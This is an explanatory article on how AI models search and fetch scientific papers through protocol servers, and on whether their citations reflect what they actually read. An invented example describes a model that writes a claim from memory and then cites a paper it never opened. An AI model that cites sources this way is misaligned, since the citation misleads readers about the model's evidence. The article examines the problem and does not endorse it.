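# How AI models reach scientific papers through protocol servers, and whether their citations can be trusted

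## The basics of protocol servers, paper identifiers and open access

A protocol server is a program that lets an AI model search an outside database and fetch its contents. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Several large collections of scientific papers now have such servers, and a model with access to one can answer a question with references to papers it has just looked up. These references look like the ones in a journal article, but the model may have cited a paper after receiving all of it, one passage or only its title.

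In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers*, Tay describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for papers on the impact of exercise on cancer. Claude had access to PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. It searched for "exercise cancer", and the server returned identifiers for the top 15 of more than 35,000 matches. Claude then requested those 15 records, received their titles and abstracts, and wrote its answer from them. The server can also supply full papers, but that would have taken another request. Tay says this access to full papers is why Claude does better with the server on requests such as finding the last sentence of a named article. Readers who see only the finished answer cannot tell from a reference whether Claude had the abstract or the full paper.

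### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the person uses, in this case Claude's web interface. It runs the conversation and passes text to the model. Each client runs inside the host and connects to only one server, so a host that connects to both PubMed and the publisher Wiley runs two clients. The server takes a request, queries the database and sends back the result. It can run on a remote machine or on the user's computer.

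Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. This protects privacy, but it also means that the PubMed server cannot compare an abstract it supplies with the sentence the model later attaches to it, because the server does not receive that sentence. Any such check has to happen in the host or afterwards.

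A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes them by who controls their use:

- Tools are functions that the model itself can call, such as a search or a fetch.
- Resources are data that the application attaches to the conversation, such as the contents of a file.
- Prompts are templates that the user picks. Silverchair, a technology company that serves scholarly publishers, gives the example of a command that generates a literature review.

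Models find papers mainly through tools. Anthropic's *PubMed* directory page lists seven, including tools that search, look up articles by citation, convert between identifiers and check copyright status. One tool fetches an article's metadata and another fetches its full text. The model decides which tools to call, so it reads past the abstract only if it calls the one for full text.

### Why the standard exists and who runs it

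Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of AI application and database. Tay describes this as the "N × M" problem, because N applications and M data sources need up to N × M connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each source implements the standard once, for N + M implementations in total. For 5 applications and 200 databases, that means 205 implementations instead of up to 1,000 connectors. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gave essentially this reason for the standard, that every new data source had required its own custom implementation.

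In the 2000s, libraries used federated search systems, which sent one query to many databases at once and merged the results. Tay recalls slow responses, broken connectors and terrible ranking, and libraries eventually replaced these systems with large central indexes. AI search services such as Elicit and Consensus also built central indexes. MCP returns to querying sources live, as federated search did. It appeals to publishers because full text can stay on their own machines, and many of them worry about AI companies training on it. Tay thinks the technology and the incentives have changed enough that the outcome may differ this time, though a live query still depends on a working connector.

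David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. OpenAI and Google announced support for it during 2025, and that December Anthropic donated the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the project's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. Under MCP's governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Core maintainers vote on written proposals, and two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision.

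Each version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is named after the date of the last change that broke compatibility with older software. The project lists 2026-07-28 as the current version, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the fifth release. Its main change was to remove the opening handshake and the session between client and server, so each request is now independent of the others, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) sets out priorities for the next release, including a standard way for servers to recognise AI agents that act while their user is absent.

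### How many servers there are

The number of protocol servers depends heavily on what one counts. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) used directories, package registries and code search to find candidate projects, meaning those that look like servers from their listing or code. Their dataset, exported in June 2026, contains 78,302 candidates. They warn that some are false positives and that some repositories contain several servers, and they have not yet measured how accurate their discovery method is.

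A genuine server may also have no users. To study adoption, Tounoussi and colleagues collected 9,200 entries in which a software project's configuration files name a server, and matched 5,975 of them to a candidate in the dataset. A match shows that somebody configured the server, but not that a model ever called it.

A later census found many more addresses and a similar gap. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, contacted 332,130 remote endpoints, which are web addresses where a server might answer. Of these, 101,363 (30.5%) opened a connection and listed what they offered, while 159,724 required credentials. The test used the handshake that the July version had retired, so it may have missed servers that work only with the newest version. Servers also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment, records 464 confirmed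 servers in one July scan, 193 of which were missing from the next scan, within three days.

At the other extreme, Anthropic lists just over 950 servers in its directory for Claude. That figure is probably more useful to someone who, like Tay, turns on a connection from a menu.

### Identifiers, records and text

One of the servers in MCP-Eco gives access to arXiv, a public archive of scientific manuscripts, with separate tools to search for, download and read papers. Tounoussi and colleagues point to an old developer report in which a background file conversion interrupted the process between downloading a paper and reading it. Finding a paper, obtaining a copy and getting its text to the model are separate steps, and publishing has its own terms for what each one produces.

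A DOI (digital object identifier) is a persistent identifier for a paper or a dataset. It starts with "10." and a number for the organisation that registered it, followed by a slash and a string that the organisation chooses. The DOI system redirects readers to the work's current web address, so a reference can still work after a journal moves to a new site, as long as the publisher updates the address. A working DOI does not guarantee free access, because the page it leads to may require payment.

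PubMed gives each record a number, the PMID. PubMed Central (PMC), the same library's archive of full-text papers, assigns a PMCID, and one paper can have a DOI, a PMID and a PMCID. PubMed itself holds citations and links to full text elsewhere, according to NCBI, the centre that runs it. A PMID therefore shows that a record exists, but the PubMed server can return the whole paper only if PMC has it. Tay puts the number of full texts available at 8 million.

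The record consists of metadata, which describes a work rather than reproducing its text. It includes the title, authors, year, journal, identifiers and licence. Tools differ in how much metadata they pass on. Zitnik Lab's *Pubmed Tools* documents a function that returns a paper's reference list along with its authors, dates, DOI and subject headings. When Tay tested Claude's PubMed connection, the metadata included no references. Both tools also return the abstract as metadata, although it is text. An abstract is the authors' own summary in a few hundred words, and it usually leaves out most of the methods and many of the limitations.

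Reading depth is how much of a source reached the model. It has four levels.

| What reached the model | How it typically arrives | What the model can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | A list of search results | That the work exists, and its apparent topic |
| Abstract | A request for an article's record | The main finding as the authors summarise it |
| Selected passages | A search that returns fragments | Particular statements, without most of their context |
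| Full text | A separate request for the whole paper | Methods, results and limitations, if the text arrives complete |

Wiley cuts its articles into passages, or chunks, and a typical search of its server returns 20 of them. In one of Tay's searches, the top result was chunk 9 of a 15-chunk article, labelled with the article's DOI followed by the chunk number. A model that takes the DOI from that label and cites it points readers to the whole article based on one passage and an abstract.

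A paper may exist as both a preprint and a journal article. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post in an archive such as arXiv, bioRxiv or medRxiv, usually before peer review. The journal article often appears months later, normally under a different DOI, and its title, analyses or conclusions may have changed. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) mentions servers that search these archives as well as PubMed and return metadata or full text. A model could therefore take a number from a preprint and cite the journal article, which is real but may not contain that number.

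Open access means that anyone can read a paper online for free. The free copy may be on the journal's site or in a repository, and it may be the published version or an earlier manuscript. Permission to process the text by machine is a separate matter. Some licences, such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), allow anyone to copy and process a paper as long as they credit it, while other papers are free to read with all other rights reserved. A model can also have access to papers that are not open. Wiley's server covers about 3 million of the publisher's articles, and Tay reached them through a beta account. Open access makes citations easier to check, because a reader without a subscription can still find the sentence that is supposed to support the claim.

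### Four questions about a citation

When a sentence ends with a correct reference, readers may assume that the model found the paper, read it and based the sentence on it. Each of these needs to be checked separately.

1. Does the cited work exist, and does the reference describe it correctly?
2. Does the work support the claim?
3. Did the model open it?
4. Did the answer depend on it?

A lookup can show whether a cited work exists. If it does not, the reference is fabricated. If the work is real but the citation gives the wrong authors, year or DOI, the reference is an altered record. Checking whether the paper supports the claim requires a person or program to compare the two. If a real paper does not support the claim, the citation is unsupported. An outsider can do both checks without knowing how the model produced its answer.

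A log of tool calls can show whether the model opened the paper and how much of it the model read. It is harder to establish whether the answer depended on the paper. A model may receive a whole paper and still write what it would have written from parametric memory, which is what it retained from training. To know whether the paper made a difference, we would need to know what the model would have written without it.

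In an invented example, a researcher asks a model whether brisk walking lowers blood pressure in older adults. The model drafts a sentence from parametric memory, saying that regular brisk walking lowers it modestly. It then searches a server for a reference, receives ten titles, and cites one of them, "Brisk walking and blood pressure in adults over 65: a randomised trial". The trial exists, its authors, year and DOI are correct, and blood pressure in the walking group did fall by a few points, so the citation passes on existence and on support. But the model wrote the claim before it searched, and it never opened the paper. Had the trial found no effect, its title could have been the same, and the model would have cited it for the same claim.

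## Datasets that link findings to papers

In the brisk walking example, the model picked its citation from a list of ten titles. A curated dataset could also have given it the trial's result. People or checked procedures select the records in such a dataset, describe them and link them to sources. A record for that trial might contain the fall in blood pressure, the number of participants and the paper's DOI.

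Web search returns pages, and the model has to find the value it needs in their text. A dataset stores each value in a typed field, such as a temperature in kelvin or a category from a fixed list, so a server can filter, sort and count records. Because a dataset has selection criteria, an empty result is also much stronger evidence that a study doesn't exist than an empty web search is. If a register covers every trial with more than 100 participants and has none on brisk walking, then probably nobody has run one that large. Each record also links to its source, so the model can cite the paper and a reader can check it.

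### One record, field by field

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a transition temperature. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) describes a database of 3,137 superconductor records that a model extracted from a corpus of 26,210 papers. One of the two entries with the highest transition temperatures is LaSc₂H₂₄, a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen.

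| Field | Content for LaSc₂H₂₄ | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The compound superconducts below its transition temperature | Search by topic |
| Value | 298 K (about 25 °C) | Filter and sort |
| Method | Measurement, not calculation | Leave out predictions |
| Evidence | The sentence on zero resistance and the effect of a magnetic field | Check the value |
| DOI | Identifier of the source paper | Find and cite the paper |
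| Version | Release of 21 November 2026 | Repeat the query later |
| Curator | A language model, followed by automatic checks | Decide how far to trust the record |
| Licence | None among the fields Lu describes | Know the terms of reuse |

With these fields, a model can search for every compound with a measured transition temperature above 250 K and get the sentence and DOI behind each value. The search needs the method field to exclude predictions. Sr₂Sc₄H₃₃ also has a value of 298 K, but it comes from a paper on predicted structures, and 41% of the records at or above 250 K are labelled as predictions. Some predictions still get through because they are labelled as measurements. A second model checked 500 records against their papers and classified 38 of the values as calculations, 15 of which the database had labelled as measurements.

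Other datasets have better licences. *RUBY* (2026), a technical report from the drug discovery company Genesis Molecular AI, comes with a dataset under an open licence (CC BY-SA 4.0). Each row gives its source, audit status and any corrections.

The fields a dataset needs depend on the subject. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the context that must accompany a value in several sciences. For a superconductor's transition temperature, this includes the pressure and the criterion used to identify the transition. Hydrogen-rich compounds such as LaSc₂H₂₄ superconduct near 298 K only under extreme pressure, so a model given only the temperature could write a badly misleading sentence and cite the right paper for it.

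### Four servers compared

Dataverse is open-source software that universities and archives use to publish research data, and its protocol server can search their catalogues. OpenAIRE, a European open-science organisation, offers a server for its graph of research metadata. Two other servers give access to knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the typed relations between them. *mcp-proto-okn* (Rose, Good and colleagues, 2026) connects models to more than 30 graphs from a US research programme. *Making Mathematical Knowledge Explainable, Accessible and Interoperable Through Large Language Model Integration* (Range, Schembera and Göddeke, 2026) describes a server for MathModDB, an expert-curated German database of mathematical models.

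| Server | What it holds | What a model can do | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataverse | Research datasets and their files | Search one installation, get a record by DOI, process a file | Usage examples |
| OpenAIRE | 350 million entities (papers, datasets, grants, people) and over 7 billion links | Query metadata and analyse citations | A testimonial |
| mcp-proto-okn | Over 30 graphs on biomedicine, the environment and other subjects | Choose graphs, query them, save a transcript | Case studies |
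| MathModDB | 229 models, in 2,153 entries | Explore the database's structure, run queries | 11 test questions and two case studies |

The Dataverse server has eight tools. The main one takes a DOI and returns the dataset's record in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. In one of Dataverse's examples, a user asks in English about a Dutch archaeological survey. The answer gives the creator, the licence (CC BY 4.0), four files, and checksums that would reveal any change to them. The DOI in the answer differs from the one in the question. Both may well lead to the same dataset, but a program that compares citations by DOI would count them as two. The version listed, "6.3 build DANS-DataStation-PATCH-10", looks like the version of the software, not of the data. Zitnik Lab's *Dataverse Tools* documents a similar lookup that returns version details and terms of use.

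OpenAIRE opened its server to the public in April 2026. It advertises the server with the claim "The AI doesn't guess or hallucinate" and supports this with praise from its own chief technology officer. A live query can supply real records, but the model still writes the sentences about them.

The mcp-proto-okn server works with graphs that share few entities and no common structure. A routing tool suggests which graphs suit a question, and other tools return each graph's structure so that the model can write a valid query. When Rose and colleagues asked for datasets on cardiovascular disease, a search for that exact category found 447. The server then looked up the category's 1,592 narrower terms, such as atrial fibrillation, and searched for those too, which brought the total to over 10,000. Without this step, a model could report the 447 as the complete set.

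The server can also save a transcript of a session, which is useful because the model does a lot of work between queries. In another case study, the model took genes from mice that had flown in space, matched them to human genes and looked up related diseases in a second graph. Rose and colleagues published transcripts of both analyses but did not measure how often routing picks the wrong graph.

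For MathModDB, Range and colleagues tested whether a tool returns the parts of the database's structure that a query needs. Over 11 questions, it returned an average of 88% of the needed parts, and 39% of what it returned was relevant. These figures don't measure how often the final answer is right, and the researchers acknowledge that the test is small and has no baseline. In a case study, an AI model fetched a Dataverse record on the synthesis of the antibiotic cephalexin, then searched MathModDB and found a matching mathematical model of the reaction. Both records came from curated collections, but the link between them needs to be checked separately because the AI model inferred it.

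Kinjo, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *TogoMCP*, ran a more informative test of a server for life-science databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 50 biology questions that spanned 23 databases, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers. The server gave a large improvement over an unaided model (Cohen's d of 1.82, or 1.82 standard deviations). With the server, the model won more than 80% of comparisons on question types with precise, checkable answers. When the researchers removed the files that describe each database's structure, the average gain fell by half a point, a borderline result (P = 0.067). Because the baseline was an unaided model, the test shows that access to the databases helps, but not that it helps more than web search would.

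### How links get made and missed

A link between a dataset and a paper can come from either one. Researchers who deposit a dataset may list the related paper in its record, or the paper may mention the dataset, usually by its accession number, the code that a repository assigns to each deposit.

Depositors often leave fields in a dataset's record empty. In *Geospatial Metadata Improves Discoverability by Connecting Datasets Across Scientific Disciplines* (2026), 99.6% of the observed citations came from datasets' related publications, so a dataset whose record names no paper can look unused. Datasets with more missing fields tended to have fewer citations, even among the 32,802 with at least one linked paper. The rank correlation in that group was −0.16, which is weak and does not show that filling in the fields would help.

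*Data Gatherer* (Marini, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors mention datasets in captions, tables and supplements, sometimes with typos, partial accession numbers or no repository name. Still, papers mention many datasets that catalogues lack. In *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts* (2026), a system that reads the text around citations extracted 1,330 distinct datasets, compared with 79 from Google and 67 from DataCite, which registers DOIs for datasets.

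The tool Data Gatherer recovers such links from the text of papers. It selects promising passages and gives them to a language model, which extracts the dataset's identifier and repository. The original version selected passages by fixed rules, such as looking for a section on data availability. Marini, Nalls and colleagues (2026) added two methods in *Data Gatherer Revisited*. One ranks passages by their similarity in meaning to a description of dataset mentions and takes the top three. The other scans the whole article for text that matches a known accession number format.

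They tested the new version on 249 biomedical articles with a small model they had trained for the task. Recall, the share of a benchmark's links that the tool finds, rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on one benchmark and from 0.31 to 0.66 on a broader one.

The difference comes mostly from how the benchmarks were made. The first has 388 links from the records of two sources, GEO for gene expression and ProteomeXchange for proteins, whose accession numbers have regular formats. Scanning for those formats reached 0.98 without the ranking step. The broader benchmark, SciLite, contains accession numbers that text-mining software found, from a wider range of repositories. Data Gatherer can scan only for formats on its list, and scanning alone reached 0.64 on this benchmark. SciLite's annotations are automatic, so some apparent misses may be errors in SciLite.

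I expect 0.66 to be the better guide for most uses, because a server could read the links in the first benchmark directly from the repositories.

 The links that nobody has recorded yet are the ones a tool like this is for.

The small model's precision, the share of its output that appears in the benchmark, was 0.44 on the first benchmark and 0.34 on the second, up from 0.35 and 0.19 with the fixed rules alone. Some of the unmatched output may be real datasets missing from the benchmarks, but some was plainly wrong, such as a grant number. Claude Haiku 4.5, reading whole articles, reached a recall of 0.999 and a precision of 0.84 on the first benchmark. Processing the 249 articles cost $17.71 with Haiku and about a fifth of a cent in electricity with the small model. Neither method's output shows whether a paper's authors produced the dataset or reused it, so a model that follows the link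 may cite the wrong paper for the original finding.

### Which papers a collection leaves out

A dataset can describe every paper it includes accurately and still mislead by omitting others. The maker of one public database of AI safety papers described each step in selecting its papers. They asked Claude for as many AI safety papers as it could find and added existing lists, which gave about 350 seed papers. They then collected every paper that cited at least three of the seeds, about 8,000 papers. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety and wrote a summary and tags for each.

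This procedure misses several kinds of work:

- Blog posts and other research outside the citation system. The database initially had nothing from Distill, an online machine learning journal.
- Early papers. A paper can cite only what already exists, and the maker suspects that 2020 and 2021 have the most gaps.
- Papers from research communities that work on the same problems but cite their own literature.
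- Relevant papers among the 5,000 or so that Claude set aside. Nobody has reported how many there are.

Selection by citation can also miss papers because citation indexes are incomplete. OpenCitations, an open index, has more than 2.2 billion citation links. According to *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (2025), OpenCitations takes references from the DOI registry Crossref only if they have a DOI in the proper field. Suppose that an index contains each citation with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. A paper that cites exactly three seeds then passes the three-seed threshold about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), while one that cites six passes 98% of the time. Papers at the edge of the field, which cite few seeds, would be the most likely to be left out, so the database would be a poor place for a model to look for neglected topics.

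Access has a similar effect. Lu's corpus consists of papers that a program could download. *Croissant Baker* (2026) points out that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate Croissant metadata only after somebody uploads the data, and that hospitals and governments often cannot upload theirs.

### How accurate curated records are

Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014), in *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, noted that people had assumed manual curation to be highly accurate. In *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, researchers rechecked 4,111 of their own yeast records and found errors in about 4%. At that rate, if errors are independent, an answer that draws on 20 records has a 56% chance of including at least one with an error.

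Errors also spread between databases. Genesis Molecular AI used AI agents to compare records in ChEMBL and BindingDB, two large databases of drug activity, with their source documents. One patent reports 885 compounds that inhibit a protein called FLAP, but both databases had assigned them to flap endonuclease 1, an unrelated protein with a similar name. A model that searched either database for inhibitors of flap endonuclease 1 would have received 885 real measurements for the wrong protein. Comparing the two databases would not have revealed the mistake, because ChEMBL had imported it from BindingDB.

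The audit removed 486,600 of 1.24 million checkable records. About 70% of the removals came from groups that the company dropped entirely because at least a fifth of their sampled compounds had errors, so the share of records removed is not an error rate.

Databases that models build have the same problem, and their measured accuracy depends on the test. In Lu's audit, 93.4% of 500 records had a value that appeared in the paper and a passage about the right material, according to the first of two judging models. Manoj and colleagues compared their database of optical crystal properties with human-curated values and found 30 of 112 accepted values (27%) defective. Their test was stricter because it also counted a correct number under the wrong label or condition as an error.

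Wrong values tend to collect at the extremes of a dataset, where people often search. In a simulation by Manoj and colleagues, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values before cleaning. The highest transition temperature for iron-based superconductors in Lu's database is 109 K, listed for iron selenide, but that figure is for an atomically thin layer on another material. Bulk iron selenide has a transition temperature of about 8 K.

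A record can also go out of date. It keeps what the curator read until somebody revises it, even if the authors later correct the number, the journal article differs from the preprint, or the paper is retracted.

*Affinage* (2026) describes a collection of model-written gene summaries, 66 of which (0.34%) cited a paper that was absent from the text supplied to the model. An automatic check can catch this error, but it cannot verify that a summary describes its paper correctly. A model that cites a paper after reading only such a summary has weaker evidence than if it had read the abstract, because it is relying on another model's account.

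In all these cases the DOI or patent number can be correct, which makes the error look well sourced. The stored evidence sentence is more useful for catching it. For example, one record in Lu's database gives iron selenide a transition temperature of 6.5 K, but its evidence sentence describes films that were not superconducting down to 6.5 K. Readers can see the mistake from that sentence, whereas with only a DOI they would have to open the paper.

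## How a server turns an identifier into text a model can read

The DOI 10.1038/nature12373 identifies "Nanometre-scale thermometry in a living cell", a 2013 *Nature* article. To get from a DOI like this to the paper's text, a server has to look up the record, find a copy it can download, convert the file to text and return as much of it as fits. *Paper Search MCP*, an open-source server that covers more than twenty scholarly sources, has tools for each step.

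### Listing and calling tools

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The messages below follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and use the server's real tool names, but the descriptions are invented and some fields are missing.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {"tools": [
  {"name": "get_crossref_paper_by_doi",
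   "description": "Get the Crossref record for a DOI",
   "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
     "properties": {"doi": {"type": "string"}},
     "required": ["doi"]}},
  {"name": "download_with_fallback",
   "description": "Download a paper, trying several open sources"}
]}}
```

The host gives this list to the model along with the user's question. The model can't see the code behind a tool, so it chooses by name and description, and a vague description can lead it to the wrong tool. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 856 tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

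Long lists of tools also cause problems. Mastouri and colleagues cite performance losses of 7% to 85% as the number of tools grows. The list also takes up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Dunkel (2026), in *DADL*, estimates that a catalogue of 1,833 tools needs about 142,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In Dunkel's alternative, the model searches for tools as it needs them, which takes a fixed amount of about 1,000 tokens plus whatever the searches use. Tay (2026), in *What If Claude or ChatGPT Could Search Academic Databases For You*, recommends connecting only the servers you will use.

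Once the model has chosen a tool, the client sends the call and the server replies.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_crossref_paper_by_doi",
            "arguments": {"doi": "10.1038/nature12373"}}}
```

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "Nanometre-scale thermometry in a living cell. Kucsko, Maurer, Yao et al. Nature, 2013."}],
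  "isError": false}}
```

If a tool runs but fails, perhaps because the catalogue is down, the server should set `isError` to true and explain the problem, and the client should pass the explanation to the model. Some servers instead return an empty result with no error. *Paper Search MCP* does this for BASE, a search engine for repositories. BASE requires institutions to register, and without registration the server returns zero results, as it would if no such paper existed.

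The format also doesn't require a server to state how much of a paper it returns. The `text` field could hold a title, an abstract or a whole paper, so the server has to add its own label to show which. After `download_with_fallback` saves a PDF, the model still has to call another tool, such as `extract_sections`, to get the text. Because the July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, the model must also pass the file's location or another handle from one call to the next.

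### Thin servers over existing services

Most protocol servers pass requests on to an existing interface. Mastouri and colleagues studied 116 servers from the official MCP catalogue of July 2025. Of these, 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's web API, the interface through which other programs use its service, and 92% implemented their tools as bare wrappers around it. The first figure probably overstates the share among all servers, because the researchers included only vendors with a public API.

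Among the 42 servers whose tools they could compare with the underlying API, the median server exposed 19% of the available operations. The missing operations may include the one that returns a paper's full text. Docs.rs' *papers-mcp* describes a server for OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, with 21 tools for finding works, authors, journals and funders. OpenAlex also offers PDF downloads, but none of the 21 tools requests them. A model with only this server can look up our *Nature* article by DOI but can't read it.

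Pan and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory deliberately built thin servers. These gave Claude access to established research services for moving files, running code on remote computers and searching data. Instead of building new services, the team recommends using existing ones, which already handle the hard parts.

One of their servers, Rhea, covers a very large collection of bioinformatics tools, so it first shows the model a single search function and then adds the tools that match the search. In a test with 380 queries, Rhea found the right tool least often when it searched names alone, and did better as the team added descriptions and documentation. Managing users' credentials on a hosted server was complicated enough that the team ran the servers on users' own machines.

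Claude often recovered from errors. When a file transfer failed because of a wrong path, it read the error message and resubmitted the transfer with the right one. But it also repeated mistakes within a session and sometimes left tasks unfinished. The team gives no success rates, and its services run computations rather than fetch papers, so its report is better evidence about how to build a server than about how often one works. The researchers also describe a batch of 49 copper structures, while Claude's summary, which they reproduce, reports 50. The two counts may come from different runs.

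### From the DOI to an open copy

Crossref, the agency that registers DOIs for most journal articles, supplies the record for our DOI. Some of its records contain links to the publisher's full-text files, with the version and intended use of each. Crossref's *Text and data mining* documentation distinguishes these links from the page the DOI leads to, which often has only basic information and an abstract. A server that follows the DOI and extracts the text of that page may therefore get the abstract instead of the full paper.

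If the publisher's copy isn't free, the server needs another one. *Paper Search MCP* tries sources in this order:

1. The source that supplied the record, if it has files.
2. OpenAIRE, CORE, Europe PMC and PubMed Central (PMC).
3. Unpaywall, a service that takes a DOI and returns the location of any free, legal copy.
4. Sci-Hub, which distributes papers without publishers' permission, but only if the user turns it on.

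Other tools use fewer steps. The *PDF Retrieval* guide for paperscraper describes a downloader that saves XML, a structured text format, when it can't get a PDF.

Crossref holds no files, so the first step fails for our article. If the second finds nothing either, the server queries Unpaywall. Apify's *Unpaywall Open Access Scraper*, a commercial tool, gives this article as its sample record, shortened here:

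```json
{"doi": "10.1038/nature12373",
 "is_oa": true,
 "oa_status": "green",
 "best_oa_host_type": "repository",
 "best_oa_version": "submittedVersion",
 "oa_locations_count": 3}
```

"Green" means the free copy is in a repository, not on the journal's site. Here the copy is an arXiv preprint, but a model that reads it will probably cite the *Nature* DOI it started with. The record lists three open copies, so a server with a different fallback order might return another.

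The substitution also works the other way. According to OpenAlex's *Unpaywall* page, looking up the DOI of a bioRxiv preprint that later became a journal article returns the journal article's open-access status. A server might then report that a paper is closed when its preprint is free.

Preprints are also the easiest papers to get. In *Paper Search MCP*'s table of sources, the only ones with an unqualified tick for searching, downloading and reading are four preprint archives: arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and the cryptography archive IACR. The entries for PMC and Europe PMC apply only to open-access papers, and those for CORE depend on the record.

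A server that relies on Unpaywall alone to find free copies could miss papers that anyone can download. Unpaywall covers only DOIs from Crossref and returns "not found" for the rest, and arXiv registers its own DOIs with another agency, DataCite. Also checking OpenAlex for open copies doesn't help much for Crossref DOIs, because the same team runs both services and moved Unpaywall onto OpenAlex's database in late 2025.

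Europe PMC has a different gap, which affects records that have no PMC number. In *How to access full text for articles without PMCID*, Gaherwar (2026) asked Europe PMC's developers how to get the text of these records. They pointed to bulk files of open-access papers, but each of those files is also matched to a PMC number.

### Prices and limits

Most of these services are free for occasional use. A server with many users can reach their limits quickly.

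| Service | What it supplies | Access terms |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Metadata for around 180 million works, some with links to full text | Free; 5 DOI lookups a second, or 10 with an email address |
| OpenAlex | Metadata and cached copies of more than 50 million open papers | DOI lookups free; $1 per 1,000 searches; $10 per 1,000 PDFs |
| Unpaywall | Locations of open copies | Free with an email address; up to 100,000 calls a day |
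| PMC | Full text, mainly biomedical | PDF downloads for open-access papers only |
| Europe PMC | Full text, mainly in the life sciences | Free bulk files; XML updated weekly, PDFs monthly |
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | Free |
| CORE | Papers collected from repositories | Free; key recommended, since requests without one can time out |

OpenAlex gives each user a daily allowance of $1 with a free key, or $0.10 without one, according to its *Example costs*. At a cent per PDF, that pays for 100 papers a day with a key and 10 without. A model that checks the references of one long review could use up the allowance. OpenAlex also sets a limit of 100 requests a second, according to its *Authentication & Pricing* page.

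Crossref has tightened its API rate limits twice in a year. The API receives around 1 billion requests a month, and traffic has tripled in five years, according to Crossref's *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits*. Since July 2026, Crossref has allowed only one search per second, or three for users who give an email address. Paying customers can make 150 requests of any kind per second, according to Crossref's *Access and authentication* page.

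The July change matters particularly for protocol servers. According to *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), Crossref now counts requests by email address, and people who share a default address share its limit. If a server's developer puts one address in the code, all of the server's users share a limit of ten lookups a second, and one user's lookup could fail because of other users' requests.

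### Licences and publishers' own servers

The PDFs in OpenAlex's cache keep their original copyright, and OpenAlex grants no extra rights to them. It lists the licence of many papers, so a server can download only those under a licence such as CC BY. The model would then have to work from the abstracts of papers that are free to read but have no open licence.

When a paper has no open copy, its publisher may offer its own server. These servers often cost money and may return excerpts. Tay lists Wiley's server, which returns excerpts, among the paid options. Tay's library also subscribes to Consensus, an academic search service whose server allows 1,000 searches a month, with 20 papers per search.

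*Paper Search MCP* can request articles from Elsevier's ScienceDirect for users with access, but only if they explicitly ask for full text. It labels each response as full text, abstract only or unavailable. The developers have tested this with sample data but not with a live subscription. Still, such labels are easy to add, and every server that returns papers should probably have them.

### From file to text

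The file format determines how much of a paper's content and structure reaches the model. XML from PMC or Europe PMC labels headings, paragraphs, tables and references, so a program can extract a table with its rows and columns intact. A PDF stores characters and their positions on the page, so software has to work out which characters form a sentence, a column or a footnote.

Extraction damages tables and equations most. Suppose the trial of brisk walking has a table of blood pressure before and after the programme, for a walking group and a control group. Extraction might reduce one row to "Systolic 142 137 141 140". The numbers are correct, but if the column headings have ended up elsewhere, the row doesn't show which numbers belong to the walking group, and a model may assign them to the wrong one. Equations can lose their superscripts, so that 10⁻⁵ becomes "10-5". A claim based on such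 text could be wrong even though the model read the right paper and copied what it received.

OpenAlex converts its PDFs to XML with GROBID, a program widely used for scholarly papers. In its *Fulltext* documentation, OpenAlex calls GROBID the state of the art but warns that a "meaningful share" of the files contain errors, without giving a number. The errors include missing or duplicated references, wrong titles and authors, and sections that break off early. Sometimes GROBID finds a paper's own DOI in the page header and lists the paper among its own references. OpenAlex passes on GROBID's output unchanged, and suggests that users compare the extracted title and authors with its catalogue.

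Some files produce no text. OpenAlex has more than 50 million PDFs but only about 43 million XML versions, so at most 86% have usable output. GROBID can't read scanned pages, so it can't process many older papers. MCP allows tools to return images, so a server could send the scanned pages to a model that can read them, though this would use more tokens.

A mistake in the server's code can have the same effect as a bad scan. OpenAlex's XML files come in two layouts because it used more than one version of GROBID. A program written for one layout returns nothing for the other and reports no error.

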